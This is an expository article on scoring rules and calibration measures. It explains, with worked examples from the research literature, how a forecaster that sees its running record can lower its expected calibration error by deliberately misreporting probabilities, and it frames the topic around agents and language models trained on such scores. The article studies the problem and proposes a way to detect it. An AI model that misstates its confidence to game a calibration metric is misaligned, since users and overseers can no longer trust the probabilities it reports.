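# How agents that can see their running score game calibration metrics

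## Calibration, scoring rules and honest reporting

A probability forecast attaches a number to an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls this year. Weather services issue such forecasts daily, competitors in forecasting tournaments make them about politics and economics, and developers now train language models to state how sure they are of an answer. One outcome cannot show whether 70% was the right number, so forecasters are judged by a score computed from many forecasts and their outcomes. That score may decide a forecaster's fee, prize or reputation, or, for a language model in training, how the training algorithm changes the model. A forecaster who can watch the score change as outcomes come in may find ways to improve it without forecasting better, and some scores allow this more than others.

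### Calibration on a ten-day record

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The table shows an invented record of ten rain forecasts, with penalties in the last two columns that are discussed later.

| Day | Forecast | Rain? | Squared error | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
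| 2 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 80% | no | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 20% | yes | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 7 | 80% | no | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 4 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

It rained on three of the five days with an 80% forecast, or 60%, so those forecasts were 20 percentage points too high. It rained on one of the five days with a 20% forecast, which matched the forecast exactly.

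A calibration measure turns gaps like these into one number, with lower being better. The best-known is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, write out as follows. For each value v that the forecaster used, count the number of uses n(v) and the frequency f(v) with which the event then happened. With T forecasts in all,

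ECE = sum over v of (n(v)/T) × |f(v) − v|.

Here that gives 5/10 × 0.20 + 5/10 × 0 = 0.10.

Some of that 0.10 may be luck. Suppose the chance of rain really was 80% on each of the five days and the forecaster knew it. The probability of rain on exactly four of the five days is only 0.41, so even if the forecaster reported honestly, there would be a gap more often than not. This error typically shrinks like 1/√T as the length of the record, T, grows. An honest forecaster should still expect some of it at any finite length, and it is the part of the error that a dishonest forecaster can hope to remove.

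A low ECE requires very little knowledge. Someone who forecast a 40% chance of rain on all ten days would have a single group of forecasts, and because it rained on four of those days, their ECE would be zero. That is a better score than the forecaster in the table received, but the forecasts would not help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A real forecaster would not know the 40% in advance, but climate records usually supply a good guess. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes the standard point that predicting the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) adds that finer predictions would let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

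### The Brier score and the worry about hedging

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had disagreed for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One problem was what he called "hedging" or "playing the system". A forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather, and so forecasts something other than what he thinks will happen. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, recounts an example from 1951 by Brier and a co-author, in which the best single temperature to forecast depends on the scoring rule, even though the forecaster's beliefs about tomorrow stay the same. The best answer is the most probable temperature if the score counts exact hits, the median if it averages the absolute errors, and the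 mean if it takes the root-mean-square error.

Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and that the bureau score each one by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences, so lower is better. For the table it is 0.22. (Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event, so his figures are halved here.) He tried it on ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time, which would have required knowing in advance how often it would rain, would have scored 0.21. He warned that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

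Brier's own argument was about frequencies: if you must give the same forecast every time, the best one to give is the frequency with which the event occurs. The stronger claim concerns beliefs about a single event, and its proof takes two lines. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability p, and let it report r. The event happens with probability p, at a cost of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, at a cost of r². So

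expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r²

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, their expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 60% and reports 80% therefore raises their expected loss from 0.24 to 0.28.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if, as here, no other report does as well. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome looks like a reasonable loss, but it isn't proper. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected loss is p + r(1 − 2p), which is linear in r, so the best report is always 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes 60% expects to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% and 0.40 by reporting 100%.

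The terms "hedging" and "proper score" came into use in the 1960s. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, cite Murphy and Epstein (1967) for the definition of hedging as a forecast that differs from the forecaster's belief, and trace the concept of a proper score at least as far back as Winkler and Murphy (1968). According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy already had the strict version, in which the expected score is best if and only if the reported probabilities equal the assessor's judgments. Statisticians and economists had been approaching the same rules as a way to get people to disclose what they believe. Norton describes de Finetti's case of a geologist who gives a probability that a well will strike oil and is paid according to the score.

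Another of Winkler and Murphy's examples was the logarithmic score. The loss is −ln(r) if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not, and its average over the table is 0.64. The expected loss is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is negative below r = p, zero at r = p and positive above, so this rule is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score in how it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6; after a forecast of 0.1%, they are 0.998 and 6.9. After a forecast of zero, the logarithmic loss is infinite.

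There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and one way to derive them is from the decisions people make using a forecast. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold t. Carrying it on a dry day gives a loss of t, and going without it on a wet day gives a loss of 1 − t. Taking the umbrella has the lower expected loss exactly when the true chance of rain is above t, so a forecast equal to the true chance always leads to the right choice. Averaging the losses over all thresholds, with any positive weighting, gives a strictly proper score. Equal weights give the Brier score, up to a factor of two.

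Propriety ensures only that honest reporting gives the best expected score on a given event. The term p(1 − p) is large for events near 50% and small for near-certainties, so a forecaster who can pick the questions can get a low Brier score without skill. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answer the same questions. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* gives the example of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose co-founder had quoted a score of 0.072 on some 80 questions. A rival site could beat that by asking whether people would land on Mars by 2020 where Metaculus had asked about 2030.

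### Calibration plus refinement

The forecaster in the table has a better Brier score than the one who always says 40% (0.22 against 0.24) but a worse ECE (0.10 against 0). The two metrics rank the forecasters differently because the Brier score measures more than calibration.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) explains this by splitting a forecast into two steps. The forecaster sorts days into bins, then labels each bin with a probability. Calibration depends on how closely the labels match the outcomes, while refinement measures the sorting. Refinement is the average variance of outcomes within the bins, weighted by the number of days in each, so it is low when the days in each bin turned out alike. In the table, it rained on 60% of the days in the 80% bin, which gives a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The 20% bin has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each bin holds half the days, so refinement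 is 0.20. The calibration part squares the gaps used in the ECE before averaging them: 5/10 × 0.20² + 5/10 × 0 = 0.02. Adding the two parts gives the Brier score, 0.22.

The sum is always exact because, within each bin, the average squared error equals the variance plus the square of the average error. The squared calibration part and the ECE are different quantities, but if one is zero, so is the other.

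| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20%, as in the table | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Same sorting, with 80% changed to 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 40% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Changing the label from 80% to 60% fixes the calibration without changing the refinement, though the forecaster can know only in hindsight that 60% is the right label. The forecaster who says 40% every day has perfect labels but hasn't sorted the days at all. Foster and Hart give the opposite case. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has sorted the days perfectly but mislabelled both bins, so the refinement part is 0 and the calibration part is 1/16. Their *Proper Calibeating* (2025) shows that every proper scoring rule splits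 into these two parts if squared distance is replaced with the distance that corresponds to the rule.

Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. This seems right for expertise, but calibration measures are still useful. The correct forecast for a fair coin is 50%, yet it receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every toss. A Brier score of 0.22 alone therefore can't show whether the forecaster is poor or the weather is hard to predict, and it doesn't directly show whether "80%" can be taken at face value. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found the same trade-off across the measures in common use. Proper scores reward truthful forecasts but continue to penalize correct ones. With ECE and related measures, the penalty per correct forecast shrinks as the record grows, but a forecaster can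 lower the score by misreporting.

### Sums and groups

The Brier score is additive, meaning that each forecast has its own penalty, which depends only on that forecast and its outcome. A calibration measure groups forecasts and compares them with how often the predicted events happened in each group. Adding a forecast to an existing group can therefore change the frequency used to assess all the earlier forecasts in it.

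On an eleventh day added to the table, the forecaster is certain, correctly, that it will rain. If it says 100%, the new forecast forms its own group with no gap, and the ECE over eleven days is 0.091. If it says 80%, the forecast joins the existing 80% group, which now has rain on four days out of six. That group's gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.13, and the ECE falls to 0.073. The five earlier 80% forecasts look better calibrated, although nothing about those days has changed. The Brier score is worse after the false report, at 0.204 compared with 0.200 after the honest one, because the squared errors for the first ten days stay the same and the false report adds another. A forecaster that sees its record and cares about ECE therefore has a reason to report a probability it does not believe.

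Additivity is easy to lose by accident. Weather services often quote a Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, commonly the base rate. If the base rate comes from older data, the denominator is fixed and the skill score stays proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that it stops being proper when the base rate comes from the days being assessed, except in the limit of a very large sample. In a mostly dry month, an extra wet day raises the reference score in the denominator, so errors on wet days count slightly less than errors on dry days. The forecaster then does best by reporting a slightly lower chance of rain than it believes.

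How can a forecaster game a calibration measure when it sees its record before each new forecast, and how much must it know about the events to do so? And does a proper score still reward honesty when someone sums it over a season, awards a prize to the top-ranked forecaster, or publishes it for clients?

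## Cancelling past errors with deliberate misreports

The simplest way to game a visible calibration record is to enter easy questions at whatever confidence level will improve it. Nate Soares described this temptation in *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, on the blog Minding Our Way. He practised with a phone app that plots how often a player's answers are right at each level of confidence. If too few of the 80% answers were right, the honest remedy is to report perhaps 60% for answers that feel the way 80% answers used to. But the player can also enter a few answers that feel 90% certain as 80%, which moves the graph closer to perfect calibration. Soares found this hard to resist when he wasn't paying attention. He felt the same temptation less strongly with his personal prediction book, and he doubted that more self-control would help.

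Suppose a player has answered ten questions at 80% confidence and got seven right, and then meets five questions whose answers are certain. Entering those five at 100% gives an ECE of 10/15 × 0.10 = 0.067 over all fifteen answers, because only the first ten have a gap between confidence and accuracy. Entering them at 80% instead brings the ECE to zero, because the 80% group then has 12 right answers out of 15, which is exactly 80%.

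The Brier score, however, gets worse. Each of the five false entries adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the total squared error, which rises from 2.2 to 2.4, and the average rises from 0.147 to 0.160. Of the score's two parts, calibration improves from 0.007 to zero, but refinement worsens from 0.14 to 0.16 because the player has put five answers it was certain about in the same bin as doubtful ones.

### Coin flips and certainties

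A forecaster who regularly faces events with certain outcomes can remove the error completely. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with an example inspired by one in Qiao and Valiant's *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). Events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then an event that cannot happen, then an event that must happen. The forecaster knows the pattern and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. With 100 blocks, the forecaster makes 300 forecasts.

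| | Coin lands heads | Event that cannot happen | Event that must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Strategic forecasts if the coin landed heads | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Strategic forecasts if the coin landed tails | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The honest forecaster makes no mistake on the certain events and gives the right probability for every flip. But the number of heads in a hundred flips differs from fifty by about four on average, so chance alone produces an expected ECE of 4/300, or about 0.013.

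The strategic forecaster also says 50% for each flip. If the coin lands heads, the 50% group has one success too many, so the forecaster falsely says 50% for the event that cannot happen. If the coin lands tails, the group has one success too few, so it falsely says 50% for the event that must happen. Either way, each block adds one event that happened and one that didn't to the 50% group, and the ECE is zero at the end of every block.

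To achieve this, the forecaster ignores what it knows about one certain event in every block. This doubles its Brier score, from 100 × 0.25/300 = 0.083 with honest reports to 0.167 with strategic ones.

Qiao and Valiant's own version raises the Brier score much less, because all the flips come before the certain events. Most of the heads and tails have already cancelled out when the forecaster starts misreporting. Suppose 54 of 100 flips landed heads. The forecaster says 50% for eight events that cannot happen, which makes 54 successes out of 108, and is honest about the other 192 certain events. Eight is also the average difference between the numbers of heads and tails in 100 flips. The ECE is again zero, and the Brier score rises only from 0.083 to about 0.090. Qiao and Valiant call this a "cover-up". Foster and Hart call it "backcasting", since the forecaster uses outcomes it can foresee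 to disguise its earlier misses.

### The price of a repair

One formula gives the cost in all these cases. Suppose a forecaster has used the value v several times, and the events have happened D times fewer than v implies. In Soares's game D is 1, because 80% of ten is eight and only seven answers were right. The forecaster now meets an event that it believes has a higher probability, q, and reports v. On average, this closes q − v of the shortfall and adds (q − v)² to the squared error. Closing the whole shortfall therefore takes about D/(q − v) misreports, and the expected cost in total squared error is

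D/(q − v) × (q − v)² = D × (q − v).

Entering certainties at 80% takes five misreports, with a total scoring loss of 0.2, as before. Using answers that are 90% certain, as in Soares's account, takes about ten misreports but reduces the loss to 0.1. Smaller misreports therefore make the same repair with a smaller total loss, provided there are enough questions. If the events have happened too often, the forecaster needs events less likely than v, and the same formula applies with the difference reversed.

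A forecaster that misreports on uncertain events can't plan the exact number of misreports in advance, because the outcomes depend partly on chance. But it can watch the record and stop when the group balances. I don't expect a Brier score published next to the ECE to expose much of this, because a forecaster with many suitable events can repair its record while worsening its Brier score so little that the change looks like a run of slightly harder questions.

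### Short records and long ones

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that a calibration score over a short run is improper and so encourages hedging. Suppose a forecaster has said 60% on nine days and it rained on five of them. For the tenth and last day, radar indicates a 90% chance of rain. If the forecaster says 90%, that forecast forms its own group, the small gap between 60% and five wet days out of nine remains, and the expected ECE is 0.058. If the forecaster says 60% instead, there is a 90% chance that the 60% group ends with six wet days out of ten, which closes the gap, and the expected ECE falls to 0.010. This misreport doubles the expected Brier loss for that day, from 0.09 to 0.18.

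The best report here depends on the previous nine days, which it would not under a proper score. If it had rained on six of those days instead of five, reporting 90% would have been better (0.078 against 0.090), even with the same radar and belief about tomorrow.

Seidenfeld argued that the score gives the forecaster a reason to report as if it lacked part of its evidence. For example, the forecaster may know from radar that tomorrow belongs to a small class of days that are almost certainly wet. It reports as if it knew only that tomorrow belonged to a larger class, because the frequency of rain in that class is easier to predict.

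A longer record shrinks the strategic forecaster's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The honest forecaster's error comes from chance, so it averages out over time. In the coin example, the expected honest ECE falls from 0.013 with 100 blocks to 0.0013 with 10,000 and 0.00013 with a million, in line with the 1/√T rule. The strategic forecaster's ECE is zero at each of these lengths.

The repair also requires a smaller share of misreports as the record grows. If the flips come first, the forecaster needs about 8 misreports in 300 forecasts, 80 in 30,000, or 800 in three million. That share shrinks at the same rate as the error the misreports remove. By the formula above, the reduction in ECE is always twice the increase in the Brier score, so a forecaster that cares about both has the same reason to misreport in a long record as in a short one. But the absolute gain is smaller in a longer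 record, which could matter if misreporting has a fixed downside, such as the risk of embarrassment when a client notices a 50% forecast for a certainty.

The error from honest reporting vanishes only in the infinite limit, where Seidenfeld thought calibration was useless for a different reason. A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) and who learns each outcome before the next forecast is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run. This holds for every coherent forecaster, however much they disagree, so long-run calibration gives none of them a reason to prefer one set of opinions to another.

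### Do other calibration measures have the same weakness?

The ECE groups forecasts only if they are exactly equal, and researchers have proposed several less strict measures. Haghtalab and colleagues checked the common ones by looking for a sequence of events on which an honest forecaster scores much worse than a strategic one. Their results add up errors over the whole record, so the table divides them by the number of forecasts, T, to match the averages used so far.

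| Measure | What it captures | Strategic error | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Gap between each stated value and the observed frequency | 0 | Does not shrink |
| Maximum swap regret | Loss that could have been avoided by replacing each stated value with a better one, under the least favourable proper score | 0 | Does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | Bias after neighbouring values are allowed to offset each other | 0 | Order 1/√T |
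| Distance from calibration | Smallest change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated | 0 | Order 1/√T |
| Interval calibration error | Gaps within ranges of values, plus a charge for wide ranges | 0 | Order 1/√T |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | A variant of smooth calibration error | 0 | Order 1/√T |
| U-calibration error | Excess loss over the best constant forecast, under the least favourable proper score | Order 1/T | Order 1/√T |
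| Average loss under a proper scoring rule | Loss on each forecast separately | No gain from misreporting | Lowest possible |

The blocks of one coin flip and two certain events produce the four rows with a strategic error of zero and an honest error of order 1/√T. A small change to the blocks stops the honest forecaster's ECE from shrinking as the record grows. Suppose each coin has a different probability of heads, between 25% and 75%. The honest forecaster then gives a different forecast for every flip, so each flip forms its own group, with a gap of at least 0.25 however the coin lands. A third of all forecasts are for flips, so the honest forecaster's ECE is always at least 0.083. The strategic forecaster says 50% for every coin, cancels the error in each block as before, and gets an ECE of zero.

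Part of that difference arises because tiny changes in forecasts can greatly change the ECE. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, point out that someone who says 50% every time, when half the events happen, has an ECE of zero. If the same person shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount, every forecast becomes its own group and the ECE jumps to about 0.5. Weather services usually round to the nearest 5% or 10%, which prevents most of this effect.

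Proper scores, in the last row of the table, are the exception, but Haghtalab and colleagues call them incomplete because they keep penalizing correct forecasts. A measure is complete if the error it assigns to correct forecasts vanishes as the record grows, and sound if the error it assigns to wrong forecasts stays large. Gokul and colleagues proved that no sequential measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, although a well-designed one can make the gain from lying extremely small.

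### Gaming a record of fair coins

The examples so far rely on certain or nearly certain events, but Qiao and Zheng found that for some measures, leaving such easy questions out of a contest doesn't help. They considered a record made up entirely of fair coin flips, where 50% looks like the only sensible forecast, and showed that a forecaster can get a far lower smooth calibration error by straying slightly from 50%.

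The smooth calibration error gives each forecast p a weight f(p) between −1 and 1, which may change by at most 0.01 for each percentage point of difference between forecasts. The error is the largest sum of f(p) × (outcome − p) that any such weights can produce, divided by the number of forecasts, T. Because the weights change slowly, forecasts of 50% and 52% count almost as one group.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 10,000 flips of a fair coin. It says 50% for heads on each of the first 5,000, and 2,535 land heads, a surplus of 35. It then says 52% on each flip, which reduces the surplus by 0.02 per flip on average. The surplus is gone after roughly 1,750 flips. The 50% forecasts still have 35 heads too many, and the 52% forecasts have 35 too few. The weights on the two values differ by at most 0.02, so the weighted sum is at most 0.02 × 35 = 0.7, down from 35. The misreports add about 0.7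 to the total squared error, or 0.00007 per forecast over all 10,000 flips.

The forecaster then repeats the process on the remaining flips, predicting 50% for half of them and correcting past errors in the other half. Each round uses up at least half of the remaining flips, so there are few rounds, and the last correction comes near the end. Qiao and Zheng proved that the forecaster's total error and distance from calibration grow only like a power of log T, while an honest forecaster's grow like √T.

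This strategy would backfire under the ECE. The 52% forecasts would form a separate group, so their shortfall of 35 would add to the 50% group's surplus of 35 instead of offsetting it. Qiao and Valiant note that for a record of fair flips alone, saying 50% every time is the best strategy under the ECE. The smoother measure is less sensitive to meaningless changes in the forecasts, but here that also makes it possible to game.

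Haghtalab and colleagues extended the result from fair coins to any list of independent events whose probabilities the forecaster knows in advance, as long as those probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's average smooth calibration error is then of order 1/√T, and a strategic forecaster can reduce it to order (log T)^1.5/T. Ignoring constants, the honest error is 0.01 and the strategic error 0.003 for 10,000 forecasts, and they are 0.001 and 0.00005 for a million.

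When the probabilities differ from event to event, the strategy does more harm than a two-point nudge, because it replaces the individual probabilities with averages over long stretches of the record, adjusted to cancel the bias so far. A user would see one or two numbers repeated over thousands of different events. The theorem guarantees that a forecaster can lower its smooth calibration error this way, but its Brier score could rise a great deal.

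### When later events cannot help

To repair the record at a given forecast value, a forecaster needs later events whose probabilities are on the correct side of that value. If too many of the events forecast at 50% have happened, the forecaster needs events with a probability below 50% to report as 50%. Reporting 50% for more likely events would add to the surplus.

Qiao and Valiant turned this into a method, which they call "sidestepping", for proving how much calibration error is unavoidable when an opponent chooses the events. The opponent begins with fair coins and watches the forecaster's record. If the 50% group has too many heads, the opponent switches to coins that land heads 75% of the time. If it has too few, the opponent switches to coins that land heads 25% of the time. After a switch to 75%, predicting 50% would add to the surplus of heads, so the forecaster has to leave that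 error alone and start a 75% group. The opponent later moves to 87.5% or 62.5%, depending on whether that group has too many heads or too few.

This can't go on for long, because each switch halves the range of probabilities still available. With a million forecasts, about twenty switches shrink the range to one millionth, and the forecaster can then use a single value while adding almost no calibration error. Qiao and Valiant therefore used a more elaborate scheme that blocks repairs for a substantial fraction of the stretches instead of all of them. They proved that it forces a total ECE of order at least T^0.528 on any forecaster, compared with √T for honest forecasts of a fair coin. Dagan and colleagues later raised the exponent to 0.54389, according to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026).

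An opponent can also defeat the fair-coin strategy, which lets a surplus build up in the first half of the record and corrects it in the second. Qiao and Zheng let the opponent stop flipping at any time and produce the same outcome from then on. If it stops when heads are well ahead and every later event is a head, the forecaster can't offset the surplus. To guard against this, the forecaster must keep the surplus small throughout, which takes larger and more frequent misreports. The forecaster's total distance from calibration then grows at least as fast as T^(1/3).

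These bounds describe a worst case, since real weather doesn't depend on a forecaster's record, but they do suggest that a forecaster needs the right kind of days to cancel past errors. If it rained too often on days with a 20% forecast, the forecaster can compensate by reporting 20% on days when the chance of rain is 5%. A dry season will have plenty of such days, but a wet season may have none. Errors in forecasts of 0% and 100% can't be cancelled at all, because no event has a probability below 0% or above 100%. A longer record can only dilute them.

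To cancel past errors, the forecaster must also learn the earlier outcomes while it still has forecasts left to make. Qiao and Valiant point out that a program that assigns probabilities to all its cases in one batch can't cover up earlier errors, because it doesn't yet know what they are.

Within those limits, the forecaster needs little knowledge. It has to see which of its groups are running high or low, and to recognize events that are more or less likely than the value it wants to repair. It doesn't have to be certain about any event, and it can adjust as outcomes arrive. With Foster and Hart's forecast hedging, which chooses at random between two nearby values, the forecaster doesn't even need to know whether an event is more or less likely than the value.

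## Calibration without any knowledge of the events

A forecaster can become calibrated by watching only its own record, without knowing which events are likely. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) recounts that the statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test in 1982 and proved that anyone who forecasts with the true probabilities will pass it in the long run. A coherent forecaster takes its own probabilities to be the true ones, so it also expects to pass. Calibration is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for an expert, but the theorem leaves open whether someone without expertise can also meet it.

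In 1985 Oakes showed that no deterministic method can be calibrated on every sequence of events. A method is deterministic if the record so far fixes the next forecast. An opponent who knows the method can therefore work out each forecast and make it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every group of forecasts is then off by at least 50 percentage points, so the ECE is at least 0.5.

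Foster and Vohra got around this in 1998 by letting the forecaster randomize. The opponent may know the method and the whole record, but must choose the weather before the forecaster draws its forecast. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the opponent can't tell which side of 50% the forecast will fall on. Foster and Vohra proved that for any target above zero, some random method brings the expected ECE down to that target in the long run, whatever the weather.

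### Forecast hedging, one step at a time

Economists and statisticians have since found many such methods. The simplest comes from Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The forecaster uses a fixed grid of values, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For each value x it keeps two counts: the number of days n(x) on which it forecast x, and the number r(x) of those days on which it rained. The gap at x is the surplus of rainy days over what the forecasts implied:

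G(x) = r(x) − x × n(x).

The ECE is the sum of the sizes of these gaps, divided by the number of forecasts. The forecaster controls it through the sum of the squared gaps, S. Suppose it forecasts c and the outcome is a, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Only the gap at c changes, by a − c, so S changes by

(G(c) + a − c)² − G(c)² = 2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)².

The last term is at most 1, so over T days it adds at most T to S. This is negligible because S has to grow like T² for the ECE to stay large. The forecaster therefore tries to make the expected value of G(c)(a − c) zero or negative whether or not it rains, so that today's error tends to offset past errors at the same forecast value.

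If some value has a gap of zero, the forecaster can forecast that value. Otherwise, the gap at 0% must be positive, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the gap at 100% must be negative. So the gap must switch from positive to negative between two neighbouring values on the grid. The forecaster chooses between those two values at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

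For example, suppose the gap is +3 at 60% and −1 at 70%. The forecaster says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, so the expected gap at the chosen value is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0.

| Forecast | Probability | Gap | G(c)(a − c) if it rains | G(c)(a − c) if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1/4 | +3 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| 70% | 3/4 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected value | | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

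The expected value is the same whether or not it rains. It is slightly above zero because the two forecasts are ten points apart, and a finer grid of forecasts makes it smaller.

Foster and Hart prove their guarantee for a variant that divides each gap by the number of times the forecaster has used the value. On a grid with N steps, the expected ECE is at most 1/(2N) in the long run, which is 0.05 for a grid of tenths and 0.005 for a grid of hundredths. No method restricted to the grid can guarantee less. For example, if every day has an independent 5% chance of rain, every forecast on a grid of tenths differs from the true probability by at least five percentage points.

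This procedure is what Foster and Hart call "backcasting". It makes no prediction, but ensures that the past record can essentially only improve. A forecaster that hedges this way needs two counts for each value and a source of random numbers. It doesn't use data on clouds or air pressure, or anything else it may know about tomorrow's weather.

### When others see the forecast first

The random draw protects the forecaster only while it is secret. In the example, an opponent who sees the forecast first can make it rain after 60% and keep it dry after 70%. The expected value of G(c)(a − c) then rises from 0.075 to 1/4 × 1.2 + 3/4 × 0.7 = 0.825, and the gaps grow. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but a company can change its plans after reading that it will probably miss a deadline.

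Foster and Hart remove the need for secrecy by weakening the measure, so that a forecast between two grid values counts partly towards each. In the example, the forecaster announces 67.5%, and a quarter of that forecast counts towards the 60% group and three quarters towards the 70% group. The weighted gap is again 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0. The forecaster has no random draw to conceal, so the product of the weighted gap and today's error is exactly zero even if the opponent knows the forecast in advance.

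The sum of the squared gaps then grows by at most 1 a day. With eleven groups and 10,000 forecasts, the average error is at most √(11/10,000), or about 0.033, against any opponent. Oakes's opponent, who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, drives the forecasts towards 50%, where errors just above and just below offset each other. The ordinary ECE would still be large because it puts those forecasts in separate groups.

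### How small an error can a forecaster guarantee?

For the ordinary ECE with secret draws, the classical methods guarantee a total error of order T^(2/3) before dividing by T. No one improved that exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They did not say by how much, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls the improvement extremely small. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, T^0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026).

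These improvements come from a board game that models the limits on repairing a record. The cells stand for forecast values, increasing from left to right. A plus in a cell means that events happened more often than forecast at that value, and a minus means they happened less often. In each round, the opponent points to an empty cell, which stands for the probability of the next event. The forecaster may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to the right, because an event of this probability can repair those errors. It must then put a new sign in the chosen cell. The fewer signs the forecaster can guarantee will remain at the end, the smaller the calibration error it can guarantee.

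The best lower bound on the total error is still the T^0.54389 of Dagan and colleagues, so the true exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663. Ignoring constants, the best guaranteed ECE for a million forecasts is between 0.0018 and 0.0095, compared with 0.0100 under the classical bound, so the practical gain so far is slight. The proof by Dagan and colleagues doesn't give an efficient way to compute the forecasts, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* has since provided one.

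The smooth calibration error lets neighbouring forecasts offset each other. Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can keep the total smooth calibration error to order √T against any opponent, and that some opponent can force an error of order T^(1/3). *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) raised the lower bound to order √T, so no forecaster can guarantee a smaller order of error.

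The opponent makes heads more likely when heads are ahead of the forecasts, and tails more likely when tails are ahead. In a game of 10,000 flips, a surplus of ten heads raises the probability of heads to 57.5%. To reduce that surplus on average, the forecaster must forecast more than 57.5%, and to reduce a shortfall of ten it must forecast less than 42.5%. As a result, its high forecasts are too high and its low forecasts too low. These forecasts are too far apart for their errors to cancel, unlike the small adjustments that work against fair coins. If the surplus still reaches a third of √T, the opponent produces heads for the rest of the game and the surplus can never shrink.

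On an easier sequence, a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can do better than these worst-case bounds. In a desert where it never rains, Foster and Hart's method forecasts each value once and then always forecasts 0%, the only value with no gap.

### Do real forecasters balance their errors?

Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of hedging may explain some of the good calibration found in practice. They mention the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme built around forecasting tournaments, and the news site FiveThirtyEight. In a 2019 chart of FiveThirtyEight's record, events in the 10% group happened 9% of the time over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart don't accuse anyone of consciously hedging. They say it might be interesting to check whether forecasters balance current errors against past ones, but they did not do so.

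A simple first test would be to compare each forecast's error with the gap already in its group. An honest forecaster with accurate probabilities has an average error of zero whatever the gap, so errors that regularly had the opposite sign to the gap would suggest deliberate repair. This test would detect the cover-ups described in the previous section more easily than forecast hedging. In the worked example above, the expected product of gap and error was close to zero, as it would be in an honest record.

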